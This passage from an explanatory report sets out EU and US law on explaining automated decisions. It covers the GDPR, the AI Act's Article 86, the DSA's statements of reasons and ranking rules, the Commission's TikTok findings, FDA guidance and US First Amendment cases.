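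Platforms owe the public an account of the whole system. For election news, a platform should say what its ranking aims to achieve and why, who can influence it, how often its classifiers make mistakes, and what its tests show about the effects on different groups. It can do this without explaining any individual ranking or giving spammers a list of words to avoid.

The hospital owes the public a similar account of its waiting list. A patient is entitled to know her estimated risk and to have errors in her record corrected. But the hospital must also choose whether to put first the patient in the greatest danger or the one who would benefit most. That choice concerns people who are not yet ill, so the hospital should justify it to them too.

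## What must be explained by law?

In the European Union, three laws contain most of the relevant duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every field, the AI Act covers AI systems and is taking effect in stages, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms.

| Provision | Who gets the explanation | What it has to cover | When |
|---|---|---|---|
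| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person about whom software alone makes an important decision | How the software used her data to reach the result | When she asks, normally within a month |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who thinks a decision based on certain high-risk systems has harmed her | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | When she asks |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital or company using a high-risk system | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits | With the product |
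| DSA, Article 17 | An author whose post a platform removes or demotes for breaking a rule | The restriction, the rule, the facts and any use of automation | When the restriction begins |
| DSA, Article 27 | Every user | The main ranking criteria, and why some count more than others | In the terms of service |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 40 | Regulators, and in part approved researchers | The feed's risks, how it works, and data for testing it | Yearly or on request |

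### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A person subject to such a decision can use Article 15 to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law's preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* points out that this passage isn't binding.

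Most patients can't use these articles, because a doctor makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect a patient may also weaken her legal claim to an explanation. The articles are more likely to apply where no clinician is involved. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives triage chatbots and automatic thermal cameras as examples of medical software that makes decisions from a patient's data.

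In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

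The same reasoning might apply to a pneumonia score if doctors nearly always follow it. But the case was about credit, and a doctor who examines the patient and orders other tests has much more evidence than a bank clerk with a score. A patient would also struggle to prove how strongly her doctor relied on the software, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest the doctor may not know either.

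### What counts as meaningful information?

The EU's Court of Justice answered this in February 2025. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness too low. The Court said she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not, because she couldn't understand it.

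That is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. A company can provide this kind of explanation for a black box, so the ruling doesn't require interpretable models. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible, but they don't guarantee a complete one, because a counterfactual can leave out a feature that the network uses.

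Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A country can't exempt trade secrets from Article 15 altogether.

### Does the AI Act cover a diagnosis?

Article 86 of the AI Act is often described as giving patients a right to an explanation. In most cases of diagnosis, it doesn't.

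The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two main ways. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure.

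Software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays normally counts as high-risk under Annex I, so Article 86 does not apply to it. Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis for demanding explanations, but she doesn't mention this limit.

Emergency triage is the main medical exception. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) lists it separately from medical devices because it appears in Annex III. Some triage software is also a medical device, an overlap the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, both routes then apply together. On that reading, a patient could ask why software placed her tenth in the emergency department queue, but not why other software found no pneumonia on her X-ray. Since either mistake could kill her, the difference is hard to justify morally.

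The hospital's waiting list for operations is a less certain case. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but a patient who waits longer is still eligible.

Where Article 86 applies, the person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human helped make. The explanation must address the decision but need not include the computation behind a score.

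AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because of the GDPR. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says the test of an explanation is whether it enables people to challenge a decision effectively.

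For diagnostic software, Article 13 of the AI Act puts the duty on the manufacturer, which has to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that standard documentation for explanation methods could help manufacturers do this. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that could shrink this duty by applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

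National law can go further. Since 2021, French law has required health professionals to tell patients when they use a machine-learning device in diagnosis or treatment, and developers to make sure the device's users can understand how it works.

### When does Article 86 start?

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation officially applies already, but it may have little effect before December 2027. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties attached to them.

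The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the postponement doesn't mention it. A rejected job applicant could therefore argue that she has had the Article 86 right since August. An employer could reply that no system is legally a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" until the rule classifying it as one takes effect. The employer's argument seems somewhat stronger, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

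The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. But a private company that installed a hiring system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86.

### The American test for medical software

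In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must let a doctor "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used, and how well the software performed in tests. The doctor should also be able to see which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. A program that calculates CURB-65 and shows the five answers would pass this part of the test easily.

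The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays can't qualify, however well its developer explains it. The developer must show the FDA that the classifier is safe and effective, but the FDA can authorise it even if no one can follow its computation.

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can review the reasons for a recommendation won't rely on it too heavily. The experiments cast doubt on this, because doctors sometimes gave up correct answers even when they could check the system's sources. Software that passes the test may therefore need clinical trials as much as software that fails it.

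### Reasons for demoting a post

The nurse whose warning about a recalled medicine lost its reach has a clearer right to an explanation in Europe than most patients do. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must give the author a statement of reasons, even if the post was only demoted. The platform must identify the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, explain why the post breaks that rule, disclose whether it used automation, and tell the author how to appeal.

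The platform must give her the statement by the time the restriction starts. Unless the platform is small, she then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't let software alone decide her complaint. The decision has no fixed deadline, so she might win after her readers have lost interest.

Article 17 does not apply when a post ranks lower only because users are likely to prefer other posts. This is harder to judge when a platform subtracts points in proportion to a classifier's score. The platform might call a small deduction ordinary ranking, while the user who wrote the post might call it a demotion for breaking a rule. The article sets no minimum size for a demotion.

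A Dutch dispute shows how Article 17 and the GDPR can both apply to the same account restriction. In October 2023, X restricted the account of Danny Mekić after he shared a news article about the Commission's campaign for a law against child abuse material. X's software had wrongly connected the post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024, a court in Amsterdam held that X had failed to give him a proper statement of reasons. In a parallel case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision that affected him significantly, so he could also claim information under the GDPR.

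### The database of reasons

Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the first 100 days.

The researchers compared the entries with the platforms' transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies. Platforms differed greatly in what they restricted and how, and the database's categories did not always fit the decisions platforms had to report.

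Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency, but they also found that the format let platforms decide much of what to disclose. A platform could fill in every required field and still tell the public little about why it had restricted a post.

Both studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission has since changed the reporting format. A more serious limitation is that the database doesn't contain the posts themselves, so researchers can count how often platforms cite a rule but can't check whether the posts broke it. For example, they couldn't tell from the database that the nurse's warning was true.

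### What platforms owe viewers

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to state the main parameters of their ranking in their terms of service, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The simple platform described earlier would have to say that expected replies count heavily and explain why. The article doesn't clearly require it to disclose the exact weight of 10, and it doesn't entitle a viewer to an explanation of any one post's ranking.

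Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an easy-to-find version of each feed that does not use profiling, meaning predictions from personal data. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed directly and to stop the apps from switching them back. An Irish inquiry into Meta's feeds followed in May 2026.

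Very large platforms must also assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, endanger fundamental rights, elections, public health, children or people's mental well-being (Article 34). Article 35 requires them to reduce any such danger, for example by testing and changing the ranking. This is the part of the DSA that addresses harms to which each recommendation contributes only a little.

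Regulators can ask these platforms to explain how their ranking systems work and how the company tests them. Under Article 40, approved researchers can get data to study the same risks. The AI Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act by ordering the operators of AI systems built into very large platforms to explain those systems and give the office access to them. Any explanation that exists of the whole network may go to officials and not to the public.

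Researchers have had trouble getting the data. EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros for failings that included restricting researchers' access to public data.

### The TikTok findings

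The Commission has applied the rules on risk to a case much like the teenager with the weight-loss videos. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA, according to *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The feed treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

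The Commission thinks TikTok didn't properly assess this "rabbit hole" effect or do enough to reduce it. Measures to make the feed more varied didn't reduce the number of similar videos enough. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed much either, because viewing time carries more weight than what users say they want.

Better explanations would not satisfy these objections, because the teenager's feed would still be just as full of such videos. The Commission instead wants TikTok to redesign the feed. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission suggests: relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time to recommend videos, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

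TikTok, quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have direct control over what they see.

A reported 0.2 per cent of users choose the non-personalised feed, which suggests that a right to leave the personalised feed protects few people if that feed stays the same. The figure alone doesn't show whether the other users prefer personalisation, dislike the particular alternative offered, or don't know it exists.

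The findings are part of a longer investigation. In February, the European Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*.

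The Commission has not made a final decision. TikTok can reply, and the Commission has to consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Can American law compel explanations?

In the United States, requiring a platform to explain its decisions raises a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain individual moderation decisions. Florida's was especially demanding, giving a platform seven days to send the user a "thorough rationale" that included an explanation of any algorithm that had flagged the post.

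Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether states can require platforms to explain their moderation decisions. One thought Florida's requirement was probably unconstitutional, because explaining millions of decisions in detail would be so burdensome that platforms might moderate less. The other upheld Texas's less detailed requirement.

The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. Those courts must now ask, for each service, whether having to explain individual decisions unduly burdens the platform's expression. The answer could depend on whether a short automatic notice is enough or a person has to account for each decision.

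The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and orders posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett questioned whether the results express anyone's views if a company's owners use an AI model to remove hateful content and rely on it to determine what is hateful. Someone defending a duty to explain could use this argument, but the Court did not rule on it.

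*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large platforms to report on their general policies to the state, not to give explanations to individual users. Twice a year, platforms had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

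The ruling makes it risky for a state to demand the kind of public account that Pamuk and Lazar favour, at least if the state asks a company how it defines contested terms. New York passed a similar law in December 2024, and X sued to block it the following June. *Moody* left open the question of individual explanations, so an American author whose post loses its reach usually learns only what the platform chooses to tell her.
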